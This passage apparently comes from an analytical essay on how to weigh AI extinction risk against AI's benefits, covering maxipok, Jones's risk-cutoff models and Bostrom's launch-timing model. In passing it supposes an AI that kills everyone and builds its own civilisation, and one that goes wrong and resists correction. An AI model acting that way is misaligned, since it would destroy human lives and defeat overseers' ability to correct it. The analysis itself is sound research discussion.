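A more serious difficulty is that badness doesn't seem to have a matching floor. Ten times as many people in agony seems about ten times as bad. If a single good solar system nearly reaches the ceiling, then filling all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach with suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. MacAskill and Assadi point out that any chance of that outcome above one in 10²² would make the expected value of human survival negative, so a theory brought in to support maxipok would imply that extinction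 is better than survival.

One forum commenter replied that huge numbers of miserable lives are unlikely, because beings who would prefer to die could end their lives. The commenter made an exception for suffering created deliberately as a threat. A larger exception is artificial minds working in terrible conditions, since whoever runs them may also control whether they can stop.

Some use of matter and energy may produce vastly more value than any other, for example whatever physical process creates the most happiness per unit of energy. MacAskill and Assadi call this hypothetical good "valorium". A civilisation that made it would have an enormously good future, and every other civilisation's future would be close to worthless by comparison.

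Almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but people don't arrange matter at random, so the relevant comparison is with the likely uses of resources. Car factories reliably produce cars, even though almost no arrangement of steel is a working car. The evidence about likely uses is thin, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. In one survey that asked people to compare their most intense experience with their second most intense, more than half said the first was at least twice as strong. On the other hand, the perceived strength of light and sound rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so extremes of feeling may be less extreme than their causes.

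They argue that even if valorium exists, different groups may divide the future between them. If valorium is a thousand times as valuable as the alternative, and the groups that want it control 30% of all resources, the future achieves 30.07% of the possible value. If they control 31%, it achieves about 31.07%. The value achieved can fall anywhere between the extremes, and a policy that changes the shares changes that value without affecting the risk of catastrophe.

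A commenter objected that this works only for a small number of groups. If there are thousands, the good and bad ones average out and most surviving futures have about the same total value, which supports Dichotomy. The objection holds if the groups choose their values independently, but it fails if they all inherit something from the same early event, such as the goals of the first powerful AI systems or the rules for claiming other star systems, because that event would shift the average itself.

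### Do smaller changes last?

Maxipok could hold without Dichotomy if nothing except an existential catastrophe had permanent effects. The effects of wars, constitutions and even dictatorships might last for centuries and then fade, as those of ancient dynastic struggles have. A policy's effect on value given survival would then be tiny compared with the total value of a billion-year future.

MacAskill and Assadi think that the coming century could be different because those who gain power may be able to keep it. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most kinds of intellectual work, could enforce a constitution indefinitely by storing copies of itself and checking each new version against the original. Settled star systems may be easy to defend because they are so far apart, so whoever claims them first might keep them. A dictator who holds power for ten years might also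 use that time to secure twenty more, and develop AGI within those twenty. MacAskill and Assadi consider this kind of lock-in at least as likely this century as extinction.

A forum commenter doubted that AI would keep anything unchanged for so long. Even a system with fixed goals keeps learning, and new evidence can change how it understands the concepts used to state those goals. Neither side has much evidence, because no institution has lasted a million years.

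Even if only extinction had lasting effects, that would justify only a narrower rule than maxipok: maximise the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. An AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would satisfy that rule. As MacAskill and Assadi observe, the rule gives no reason to work on AI alignment, although most people who want to minimise existential risk treat alignment as a priority.

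The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt defends a less ambitious version of the all-or-nothing view. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he suggests that most ways of locking in a worse future would leave it less than 10% as good as it could have been. Those lock-ins would then count as existential catastrophes, so following maxipok would already mean trying to avoid them. He allows for exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a good civilisation and a bad one, but thinks the generalisation could still guide many decisions.

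He also complains that showing better actions exist is not enough to replace a rule of thumb, because people need practical guidance for finding them. MacAskill and Assadi's alternative is to work on "grand challenges", events in which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space as well as extinction. The topics are sensible, but a government can't use the list to choose between two AI policies.

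Cotton-Barratt's version of the assumption is the most plausible, but it is demanding to apply because the modeller has to count every seriously bad lock-in as a catastrophe and then estimate the probability of catastrophe. It doesn't support using the assumption in a model whose only bad outcome is extinction.

### Reasons that need no longtermism

Many people who want to minimise the risk of an AI catastrophe have no view about the next billion years, but may doubt that anyone can estimate the benefits of AI. A planner who looks only at catastrophe needs just its probability under each policy. To calculate value given survival, a modeller has to specify how much longer people would live, how much better their lives would be, when the improvements would arrive and who would get them. In the example of the three-year pause, with a 3% discount rate, making life after the launch a little over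 7% better was enough to change the recommendation.

The probability of catastrophe may be no easier to estimate than the benefits of AI. A reader of *Against Maxipok* objected that nobody knows how to reduce the risk from AI, because slowing down might reduce it, but so might pressing on, in case a less careful developer gets there first. The objection applies equally to expected value, which depends on the same probability. Leaving out the benefits avoids errors in estimating them, but any error in the probability remains.

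Uncertainty about a policy's benefits justifies leaving them out only if the modeller has no idea whether the policy would make the surviving world better or worse. The best estimate may then be that it makes no difference on average, in which case both objectives give the same ranking. This is a reasonable view of how a pause would affect society in a thousand years, but a much less reasonable view of how it would affect people who are ill now. If AI would bring cures, they lose by waiting, though how much they lose is uncertain.

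A second, political reason is that people who disagree about what a good future looks like can usually agree that they don't want everyone to die. Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, offered a sample question for an online debate, which asked whether any way of improving the future has moral support as wide as reducing the risk of extinction. A commenter on maxipok similarly argued that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent.

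This is a good argument for making the prevention of catastrophe a shared goal, but a weaker one for making it the only goal, since people who agree that an event is terrible can still disagree about how much to give up to avoid it. In the three-year example, catastrophe is bad under all five value nodes, yet launching is still the better choice under two of them. Everyone might accept a treaty that requires safety tests, but a treaty that delays medicine for thirty years would also need some agreement about how much the delay matters.

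Another argument is based on consent. A launch exposes everyone to its risk, including people who would refuse it. A patient may accept a one-in-five chance of dying in an operation that would probably cure them, but a surgeon who performs the same operation on a stranger without asking does something wrong, even if the odds are good. Expected value adds up gains and losses across people, so it is the same whether or not the patient consented. On this view, the benefits of AI to people who want it can't justify imposing a risk of death on people who don't.

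The consent argument is strong against a company that launches on its own judgement, but it doesn't lead to minimising the probability of catastrophe. The 0-or-1 node gives the same score to a 5% risk that the whole world has voted for and a 5% risk that one laboratory imposes in secret. Consent is also hard to apply to delay, because people who are dying might want the launch and did not agree to wait. One reply, which many moral traditions accept, is that withholding a possible cure is less serious than exposing someone to danger. Even then, the natural conclusion is a limit on the risk that anyone may impose without permission, and benefits can still be weighed when the risk is below that limit.

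### Never building AI always wins

Suppose the value node depends only on whether AI causes a catastrophe, and one option is never to build advanced AI. That option has no chance of an AI catastrophe, so it scores 1, the highest possible score. A launch with a one-in-a-trillion risk of catastrophe would score lower than a permanent ban, even if it would cure every disease.

The same thing happens when the decision is made one year at a time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of a catastrophic launch is 20% today and the rate of safety progress is 10%, meaning that each year of waiting cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. The risk is 7.0% after ten years, 0.10% after fifty and about 0.0005% after a hundred. It never reaches zero, and waiting one more year always lowers it further, so the model never recommends a launch. A modeller can avoid this by comparing only pauses of fixed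 lengths, but the longest pause will always have the lowest risk, so the modeller sets the answer by choosing the longest pause to include.

The result isn't evidence against advanced AI, although people who oppose it may be happy with the result. The same conclusion would follow for any technology with some chance of disaster, however small. For example, a nuclear reactor can't melt down if nobody builds it, but engineers don't treat that as a reason to oppose nuclear power.

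Bostrom's argument doesn't support a permanent ban either. His rule covers all existential risk, and never building AI leaves people exposed to other existential hazards that a safe superintelligence might prevent. He also cared whether humanity ever reaches the stars. If survival has an 80% chance and a billion years are at stake, removing the remaining 20% of risk is worth a delay of up to 200 million years, but not an endless one. If settling the stars requires advanced AI, a permanent ban loses nearly everything he wanted to protect.

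### Where the line falls

Whether a permanent ban is itself a catastrophe depends on the definition. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, contrasts a definition based on the end of our species, which has objective criteria, with a wider one that is "thoroughly normative". The wider definition includes the loss of humanity's potential, so applying it requires judging what that potential was and how much of it mattered. The inhabitants of a healthy, peaceful civilisation that stayed on Earth for ever might consider it a success, while a utilitarian who counted the lost chance to settle other stars might consider it a disaster.

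Three policies with invented probabilities show how much the definition of catastrophe can matter. In the first, rival companies build superintelligence, with a 6% chance of extinction and a 4% chance of permanent tyranny. In the second, a single world project builds it under strict control, which lowers the chance of extinction to 3% but raises the chance of permanent tyranny to 12%. The third is a permanent ban, with no chance of extinction from AI and a 2% chance that the powers needed to enforce the ban become a permanent tyranny. These figures exclude other hazards. The table gives the probability that each policy avoids catastrophe under three definitions.

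| Policy | Extinction only | Extinction or permanent tyranny | Permanent loss of advanced AI also counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| One world project | 97% | 85% | 85% |
| Permanent ban | 100% | 98% | 0% |

If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, the ban ranks first and the world project second. Counting tyranny moves the world project to last. Counting the permanent loss of advanced AI moves the ban from first to last and leaves the rival companies first. The objective and the chances of extinction and tyranny are the same in every column.

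The first column treats all survival alike, so only the risk of extinction affects the ranking. The world project ranks above the rival companies there because its risk of extinction is three points lower, even though its risk of permanent tyranny is eight points higher.

A wider definition of catastrophe removes this mistake but creates a smaller one of the same kind. MacAskill and Assadi count a permanent global totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe, along with a future in which an AI keeps a few humans alive much as people now conserve giant pandas. But wherever the threshold is set, some regime will always fall just on the acceptable side of it. If the threshold is 10% of the value the future could have had, a policy that raises a future from 9% to 11% changes its score from 0 to 1, while a policy that raises it from 11% to 100% leaves the score unchanged.

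## How much extinction risk would a welfare-maximising planner accept?

A planner who maximises welfare, unlike one who minimises the probability of catastrophe, may accept some risk for the benefits AI would bring if the world survives. The risk cutoff is the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still worthwhile for this planner.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated cutoffs for acceptable extinction risk with the methods economists use to value longer lives. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. The paper considers no catastrophe other than extinction. The cutoffs in the working paper range from 0.9% to 99.2%, depending entirely on assumptions about what AI would bring and how much that is worth.

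### How long to run a dangerous AI

The paper starts with an AI that people can switch on and off. Each year that it runs, it raises consumption per person by a rate g and has a probability δ of ending human life. The planner chooses T, the number of years to run it. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which any survivors consume the same amount every year for ever. Expected welfare is then

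EU = e^(−δT) × u(c) × N/ρ, where c = c₀e^(gT)

The first factor is the probability of survival. The second is one person's utility from a year of consumption at level c, on a scale where death is zero. The population N and the discount rate ρ scale the whole expression, so neither affects the best choice of T.

Running the AI for one more year reduces the chance of survival by the fraction δ. It raises utility by the fraction g × u′(c)c/u(c), where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. The planner should carry on while the gain is larger than the loss and stop when they are equal, which happens when

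u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

The left side, which Jones calls v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) converts a year's utility into money, and dividing by c expresses that money as a multiple of a year's consumption. For the United States, Jones starts from a standard figure of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years, which makes each year worth about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so v(c) today is about 6.

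If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, g/δ is 10. A year of life is initially worth 6 years of consumption, so v(c) is below g/δ and the planner switches the AI on. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and each year of life becomes worth more, until v(c) reaches 10 and the planner switches the AI off. With a 2% yearly risk, g/δ is 5, which is below the initial v(c) of 6, so the planner never switches the AI on. At 10% growth, the highest yearly risk the planner would accept at the start is 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

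Jones says that the 1% and 2% are "completely made up". They illustrate how the rule works and how much can depend on a number nobody knows.

### The curvature of utility

How long the AI runs depends on how quickly v(c) rises, and so on the shape of the utility function. Jones uses a form that is standard in economics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

The parameter γ measures curvature, or how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the natural logarithm of c, which gives log utility. The constant ū sets how much better it is to be alive than dead. Jones chooses it so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption today for every value of γ.

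If the average American's consumption today counts as 1, log utility from consumption c is 6 + ln c. Every doubling of consumption adds 0.69, however rich people already are, so utility has no upper limit. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. The first doubling adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, and however much consumption grows, utility can't rise more than a sixth above today's level of 6.

The stopping rule then gives these results for 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk:

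| γ | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Years the AI runs | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With log utility, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction for a two-in-three chance of making everyone 55 times as rich. For comparison, US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, the planner stops once people are 57% richer, because a year of life is then worth 10 times a year's consumption and another year of growth no longer justifies a 1% chance of extinction.

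All three planners leave the AI off at a 2% yearly risk because Jones gives them the same starting value of life. Whether they turn it on depends only on that value, while the curvature of their utility functions affects only how long they would run it.

Log utility also makes the recommendation very sensitive to the estimated risk. With 10% growth, the planner does best to run the AI for 1/δ − 60 years, where δ is the yearly extinction risk. That is 40 years at a 1% risk, 20 years at 1.25% and less than 7 years at 1.5%. Nobody can estimate the yearly risk from a future AI to within a quarter of a percentage point, so the 40-year figure is little use as advice. The result for γ = 2 is less sensitive because the planner never runs the AI for long.

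Rich and poor people would also choose different cutoffs, even if their utility had the same curvature, so a planner's single cutoff doesn't reflect their disagreement about a danger they all face. With γ = 2, a person who consumes half the US average values a year of life at 2.5 times their own annual consumption and would start the AI at any yearly risk below 4%. Someone who consumes twice the average values a year of life at 13 times their own annual consumption and would refuse any yearly risk above about 0.8%. Jones points out that people in the poorest countries have the most to gain from growth and would be more willing to accept the risk.

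### One gamble at launch

Jones's richer model replaces the yearly risk with a single chance of extinction when people adopt the AI. The only alternative is never to adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, giving a life expectancy of 100 years. A successful AI either raises growth to 10% or causes an immediate singularity, defined as infinite consumption. It may also halve mortality to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy to 200 years.

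If U₀ is total discounted welfare without AI and U_AI is total discounted welfare after a successful launch, going ahead is better when (1 − δ) × U_AI is larger than U₀. The cutoff is therefore

δ* = 1 − U₀/U_AI

The planner faces the same trade-off as in the three-year pause, but here the safe option carries no extinction risk. The planner would therefore accept an extinction probability up to the share of future welfare that AI would supply.

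| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2, infinite consumption raises yearly utility from 6 to 7. If the alternative were to stay at 6 for ever, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to one in seven, or 14.3%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that gain anyway, once later years are discounted, so the cutoff is half as high, at 7.1%.

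With log utility or anything less curved, the planner would accept any extinction risk below 100% for a chance at infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and so prefers γ above 1. That means choosing an assumption partly for the result it gives, although most estimates of individual risk aversion are also above 1.

Those estimates come from people choosing between ordinary incomes, and nobody has observed how much better life would be with 55 times as much to spend. The upper limit on utility is also questionable, because new products may raise the limit as well as bring people closer to it. The richest person in 1900, for example, couldn't buy antibiotics at any price. If AI invented many such products, a model with a fixed limit would set the cutoff too low.

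### Why longer life escapes diminishing returns

With γ = 2, making the AI's economic benefits infinite raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 7.1%, and halving mortality instead raises it to 29%.

Extra consumption improves years that people were going to live anyway, and each increase adds less utility than the one before. An extra year of life adds the whole utility of that year. Extinction also takes away whole years, so longer lives and extinction risk are, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units", and the curvature of the utility function has almost no effect on how they compare.

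The size of the effect depends on the rate at which the model discounts the future, ρ − b + m, where b is the birth rate and m is mortality. Jones sets ρ − b at 1%, so the rate is 2% without AI and 1.5% with halved mortality. A constant yearly benefit is worth 1/0.02 = 50 times its annual value at 2%, and 66.7 times at 1.5%. Because 75% of 66.7 is 50, a planner would accept up to a 25% risk of extinction in exchange for halved mortality. If AI halved mortality but left economic growth at 2%, the cutoff with γ = 2 would be 25.8%, so lower mortality accounts for nearly all of the 29%.

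The comparison treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though Jones acknowledges that many people would consider the first worse.

### When caring more about the future raises the cutoff

One would expect a planner who gives more weight to later generations to be more careful about extinction. In Jones's model this is true if AI brings only consumption. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the cutoff is

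δ* = 1/7 × r/(r + 0.02)

where r is the rate ρ − b + m. At 2% this gives 7.1%. At 0.55% it gives 3.1%, and as r approaches zero the cutoff does too. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling of 7 without AI, so the singularity only gets them there sooner. That gain is finite, while extinction loses a future whose value grows without limit as the discount rate falls. Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste has the same structure.

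The result is very different when AI also halves mortality. The same reduction in discounting then raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2% with γ = 2, and from 26.9% to 91.0% with γ = 3. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45%, which makes the rate r 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it. A constant benefit is worth about 182 times its yearly value at the first rate and 2,000 times at the second, so the cutoff is roughly 1 − 182/2,000, or about 91%.

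The gap is so large partly because longer lives also lead to a larger population. The model holds births per person constant, so when fewer people die each year, the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. After 1,000 years, it is about 150 times as large as it would have been without AI. Most of the extra welfare belongs to these additional people, and a planner with a low discount rate gives them almost full weight.

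Jones answers this concern with a different example, in which a fixed number of people are born each year and each lives for a fixed number of years. With no discounting, doubling their lifespan doubles the population, and a utilitarian planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% to achieve it. He concludes that the constant birth rate is not important. The example shows that the cutoff can be large without endless population growth, but 50% is well below 91%, and the population still doubles.

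If births fell enough to keep the population constant, halving mortality would not change the number of people alive in any given year, so it would not add to total welfare.

The next table compares these assumptions for γ = 2, infinite consumption and halved mortality. The top row contains Jones's results. The other rows are illustrative calculations that use his utility formula and assume a 1% birth rate, which keeps the population constant without AI.

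| What happens to births after AI halves mortality | Cutoff, baseline discounting | Cutoff, less discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Births per person stay the same, so the population grows for ever | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| The number of births a year stays the same, so the population gradually doubles | 22.6% | 34.3% |
| Births fall, so the population stays the same | 7.1% | 3.1% |

If discounting fell to zero, the cutoff would rise towards 50% in the middle row and fall towards zero in the bottom row, where the longtermist is cautious again. Low discounting therefore supports risking extinction for longer lives only if longer lives lead to more people and the planner counts those people's welfare, as the impersonal view does. Historically, birth rates have fallen as people have become richer and lived longer, so the top row is the least likely of the three.

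The bottom row will seem wrong to anyone who would like to live to 200, because the planner is indifferent between one person living 200 years and two people living 100 years each. Someone who cares mainly about people already alive would count the extra century as a large gain.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, also doubt that mortality and extinction should be treated alike. In their framework, having children can partly or completely offset individual mortality, but extinction risk is always part of the discount rate because extinction leaves no later generations to replace those who die. They find that a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it.

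### A cutoff of 0.28%

The same two economists calculate much lower cutoffs in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which they revised in April 2026. Their planner compares a world that grows by 1.75% a year under human control with one in which AI takes over all important decisions. If the AI is well aligned, consumption grows by 30% a year. If it isn't, everyone dies at once. With a 3% discount rate and a curvature of 1.5, the planner goes ahead only if the risk is below 0.28%. (At one point the text gives 0.0028%, but the table and the closing discussion agree on 0.28%.)

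With log utility and the same growth and discount rates, the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 45%, but with a utility curvature of 2, the cutoff falls to about one in 87,000.

The paper considers a case in which extinction is certain but happens later. The baseline planner would accept this in return for 30% growth if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a 3% discount rate, this is nearly the same calculation that leads the planner to refuse a 0.3% risk of extinction today, strange as that may seem. Welfare after year 196 makes up only about 0.28% of the discounted total, so losing all of it for certain reduces expected welfare by as much as a 0.28% chance of losing everything now.

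In another case, an AI starts with good goals but later goes wrong and resists correction, causing extinction after fifty years. The planner accepts about a 1.2% chance of this. If the yearly danger keeps rising as consumption grows, the planner never goes ahead in the baseline case.

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* accepts more extinction risk than *The Economics of p(doom)*, mainly because the two papers value a year of life differently. *The A.I. Dilemma* sets that value at 6 years of consumption to match US data. *The Economics of p(doom)* measures consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive and gives a person at that minimum a utility of zero. Its cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the minimum, as if an American could survive on roughly a dollar a year.

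With a curvature of 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Replacing 430 with 6, with the other inputs unchanged, raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. With a curvature of 2, a year of life would be worth about 47,000 years of consumption, and the planner would reject almost any risk. The 16% is only an illustration, but it suggests that the very low cutoffs result more from this scale than from a realistic degree of risk aversion, which is also the paper's explanation.

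The paper's tables agree with Jones that patience makes the planner more cautious when utility has a ceiling and AI's only benefit is higher consumption. The paper's text, however, says that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. That is true with log utility, where the highest acceptable risk rises from 34% to 88% as the discount rate falls from 5% to 0.2%. With a curvature of 1.5, it falls from 0.28% to 0.08%.

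*The Economics of p(doom)* warns that a single number in its utility function sets both a person's willingness to accept uneven consumption over time and humanity's willingness to risk extinction, though there is no strong reason why the two should match. The same warning applies to Jones.

### Adding ordinary growth and the option to wait

In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when the AI is off, so the planner has to choose between risky growth and no growth. The model also assumes that waiting doesn't make the AI safer. Jones mentions that if it did, it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further, and his calculations would apply from then on.

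In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, Tom Houlden (2024) lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over the years in which the AI runs. These changes cut the best running time from 37 years to 15 if utility is close to logarithmic. If utility is more curved, the planner no longer switches the AI on.

The acceptable risk falls because another year of AI now adds only eight percentage points of growth to what people would have had anyway, and because extinction is a greater loss when the world would have kept getting richer. Jones's starting rule, which allows a yearly risk of up to 1.7% for 10% growth, is therefore too lax for any economy that can grow safely by other means.

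Houlden then adds a six-month pause before an AI that brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk. The pause lowers the yearly risk to either 0.95% or 0.9%. It raises welfare only if utility is close to logarithmic and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27% of the discounted value of the future, and the losses in the other cases are around 0.4%.

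The less cautious planner has more reason to pause, and Jones's simple stopping rule helps to explain why. With 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, a planner with log utility would run the AI for 80 years and accept a 55% total risk of extinction. Over that period, lowering the yearly risk to 0.9% reduces the total by almost four percentage points. A planner with γ = 2 would run it for only five years at a total risk of about 5%, so the same improvement reduces the total by only about half a point. Stopping early already avoids most of the danger, so a pause would benefit this planner less while still delaying the gains from growth.

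This result depends on being able to switch the AI off again. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect a launch to be irreversible. In that case, a cautious planner can't limit the risk by stopping after five years, and the safety gained during a pause becomes much more valuable.

Houlden also lets the planner choose how long to pause, assuming that the yearly risk of running the AI falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. The original results include pauses of 5 and 13 years, which reduce the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6% and 0.27% respectively. Lower discounting makes the best pause longer, since the planner loses less by receiving the benefits later. In the original results, more curved utility never justified a pause. But in August 2025, Houlden reported that the code had settled on local optima, which beat similar choices but not every alternative. With the corrected code,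 pausing is optimal in some cases where the original table had no pause.

A planner could also fund research that lowers the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers that choice separately.

### Is the world without AI safe?

All these cutoffs compare AI with an alternative that carries no extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that this is a mistake if any dangerous technology already exists. Faster progress can then lower total risk by bringing protective technology sooner and by making people rich enough to want to spend more on safety. The growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high, and up to that rate a planner faces no conflict between consumption and survival. Even a planner who cared only about avoiding catastrophe would then want some technological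 progress.

How much this matters for AI depends on the background hazard of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts humanity's expected lifespan under natural risks alone at a few hundred thousand years or more, and suggests that nuclear and biological weapons shorten it by a factor of perhaps 10 to 100. If the expected lifespan were 5,000 years, a ten-year delay would carry an extinction risk of about 0.2%. That is small next to a 10% risk from AI, but larger than the 0.1% risk from an AI that was already 99.9% safe. The paper adds that AI could increase the background hazard, for example by designing deadly pathogens.

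A cutoff calculated for a single planner also doesn't predict what competing companies will do. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Once the market is large enough, the firms race to build AGI even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes doom more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size. Mergers, limits on resources and ways for firms to commit to caution can improve welfare in some cases.

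## When should superintelligence be launched if only people now alive count?

Jones's planner is indifferent between one person who lives for 200 years and two people who live for 100 years each. On the person-affecting view the two cases are very different, because the second person may not exist yet and so doesn't count. Longer life for people now alive then becomes the main benefit AI could bring, and each year of delay means some of them die before it arrives. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026) works out what this implies for the launch date.

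Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The patient must decide whether and when to have the operation. They may die during it, but will certainly die without treatment, and a better surgeon may become available later. About 170,000 people die every day, so the world without superintelligence isn't safe for the people in it.

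### Launch now or never

The simplest model has two options, launching immediately and never launching. It uses the same remaining life expectancies as the three-year pause, 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 after a successful launch. Bostrom gets the first, after rounding, by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of roughly 73. The second assumes that everyone's yearly chance of dying stays at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If the risk of failure is x, launching raises life expectancy when

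(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The risk cutoff is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life after the launch is better, so that each year is worth two ordinary years, the cutoffs rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

The 97% cutoff depends on giving a year of life in the distant future as much weight as next year. At a 3% discount rate, 1,400 years of life expectancy are worth 32.6 years today and 40 years are worth 18.2, so the cutoff falls to 44%. In this model, a launch with a 50% risk is therefore worthwhile without discounting but not at a 3% rate.

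### The risk at which to stop waiting

Few people who want a pause want it to last for ever, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Bostrom assumes a constant rate of safety progress, g, so the risk after t years is

p(t) = p₀e^(−kt), where k = −ln(1 − g)

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and k is the yearly rate of progress converted to a continuous rate, so 10% yearly progress gives k = 0.105. An individual's background hazard before launch is again 1/40.

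Waiting a little longer has three effects on someone now alive, all of which can be measured in years of life per year of delay:

- The person lives through the delay, which adds 1 year.
- The launch becomes safer, which adds 1,400 × k × p years.
- The person may die before the launch and lose a 1 − p chance of 1,400 more years. This costs 1,400/40 × (1 − p), or 35 × (1 − p) years.

It is worth waiting as long as the gains exceed the loss. They are equal when 1 + 1,400kp = 35(1 − p), which gives

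p* = 34/(35 + 1,400k)

The planner should launch as soon as the risk falls to p*, or immediately if it is already lower. With 10% progress, p* is 34/182.5, or 18.6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best policy is to wait 8.1 months and then launch with an 18.6% chance of killing everyone.

The same rule reproduces Bostrom's published waiting times:

| Yearly safety progress | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 95% |
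|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8.1 months | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 1.1 years |

The entry for a 95% risk with 1% progress is 31.4 years, but the paper prints 14.3, a misprint that repeats the correct figure for an 80% risk. A reader who rebuilt the model found the error and also got 31.4 years.

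The best delay is short if safety research achieves almost nothing, because people die during the wait for little gain in safety. It is also short if the research works very fast, because the necessary work is soon finished. The delay is longest when the risk starts high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for.

Gan's rule for an AI laboratory and Bostrom's model both weigh the safety gained by waiting against the harm of waiting, but they count different harms. In Gan's rule, an extra month of research makes later development safer but prolongs the laboratory's exposure to danger from the AI it already has. In Bostrom's model, nearly all the harm comes from deaths from old age, which Gan's rule leaves out.

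Expected life-years barely change near the best launch date, so the 8.1 months should be treated as approximate. In the 20% case, launching today gives 1,120 expected years of life, and waiting 8.1 months gives 1,120.8. Waiting ten years lowers the risk at launch to 7% but gives about 1,023 years, roughly 9% less. A planner who minimises the probability of catastrophe would therefore prefer the ten-year wait, while one who maximises the life-years of existing people would reject it.

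### Most people will not die in the next few years

The model gives everyone the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. This produces the right average of 40 remaining years but puts too many deaths early. In a world of about 8 billion people, a 2.5% death rate means 200 million deaths a year, whereas the 170,000 daily deaths in the paper's introduction come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8%. The actual rate is lower because most people now alive are young enough that their deaths are decades away.

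The timing rule depends on how many people die during the wait, not on later deaths. For example, with an annual death rate of 0.8% and safety work that cuts the risk by 10% a year, the risk at which to launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the wait is then about ten years instead of eight months, even after allowing for some ageing of the population.

Both calculations use the same objective and the same AI risks, but they differ in their assumption about when people die of ordinary causes. Demographers know this timing well, and the assumption about it has a larger effect here than most of the refinements that follow. It doesn't change the 97% cutoff, because the choice between launching now and never launching depends only on total life expectancy.

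### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds three refinements to the basic model while keeping its constant death rate. The table shows their effects when safety progress is 10% a year.

| What the planner maximises | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| Life-years, discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.1% |
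| The same, with life after launch twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 24.7% |
| The same, with caution about gambling on lifespan | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 20.6% |

Discounting shrinks the value of the long life after a launch, so the ordinary year that people live while they wait matters more by comparison. That year accounts for about one twenty-eighth of the benefit of waiting a year if there is no discounting, and about two-thirds at a 3% discount rate.

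This favours a later launch, as in the three-year pause, unless life afterwards is so much better that impatience to reach it matters more. In Bostrom's formula, the balance tips when life after the launch is better by a factor of

1 + (m₀ − m₁)/k

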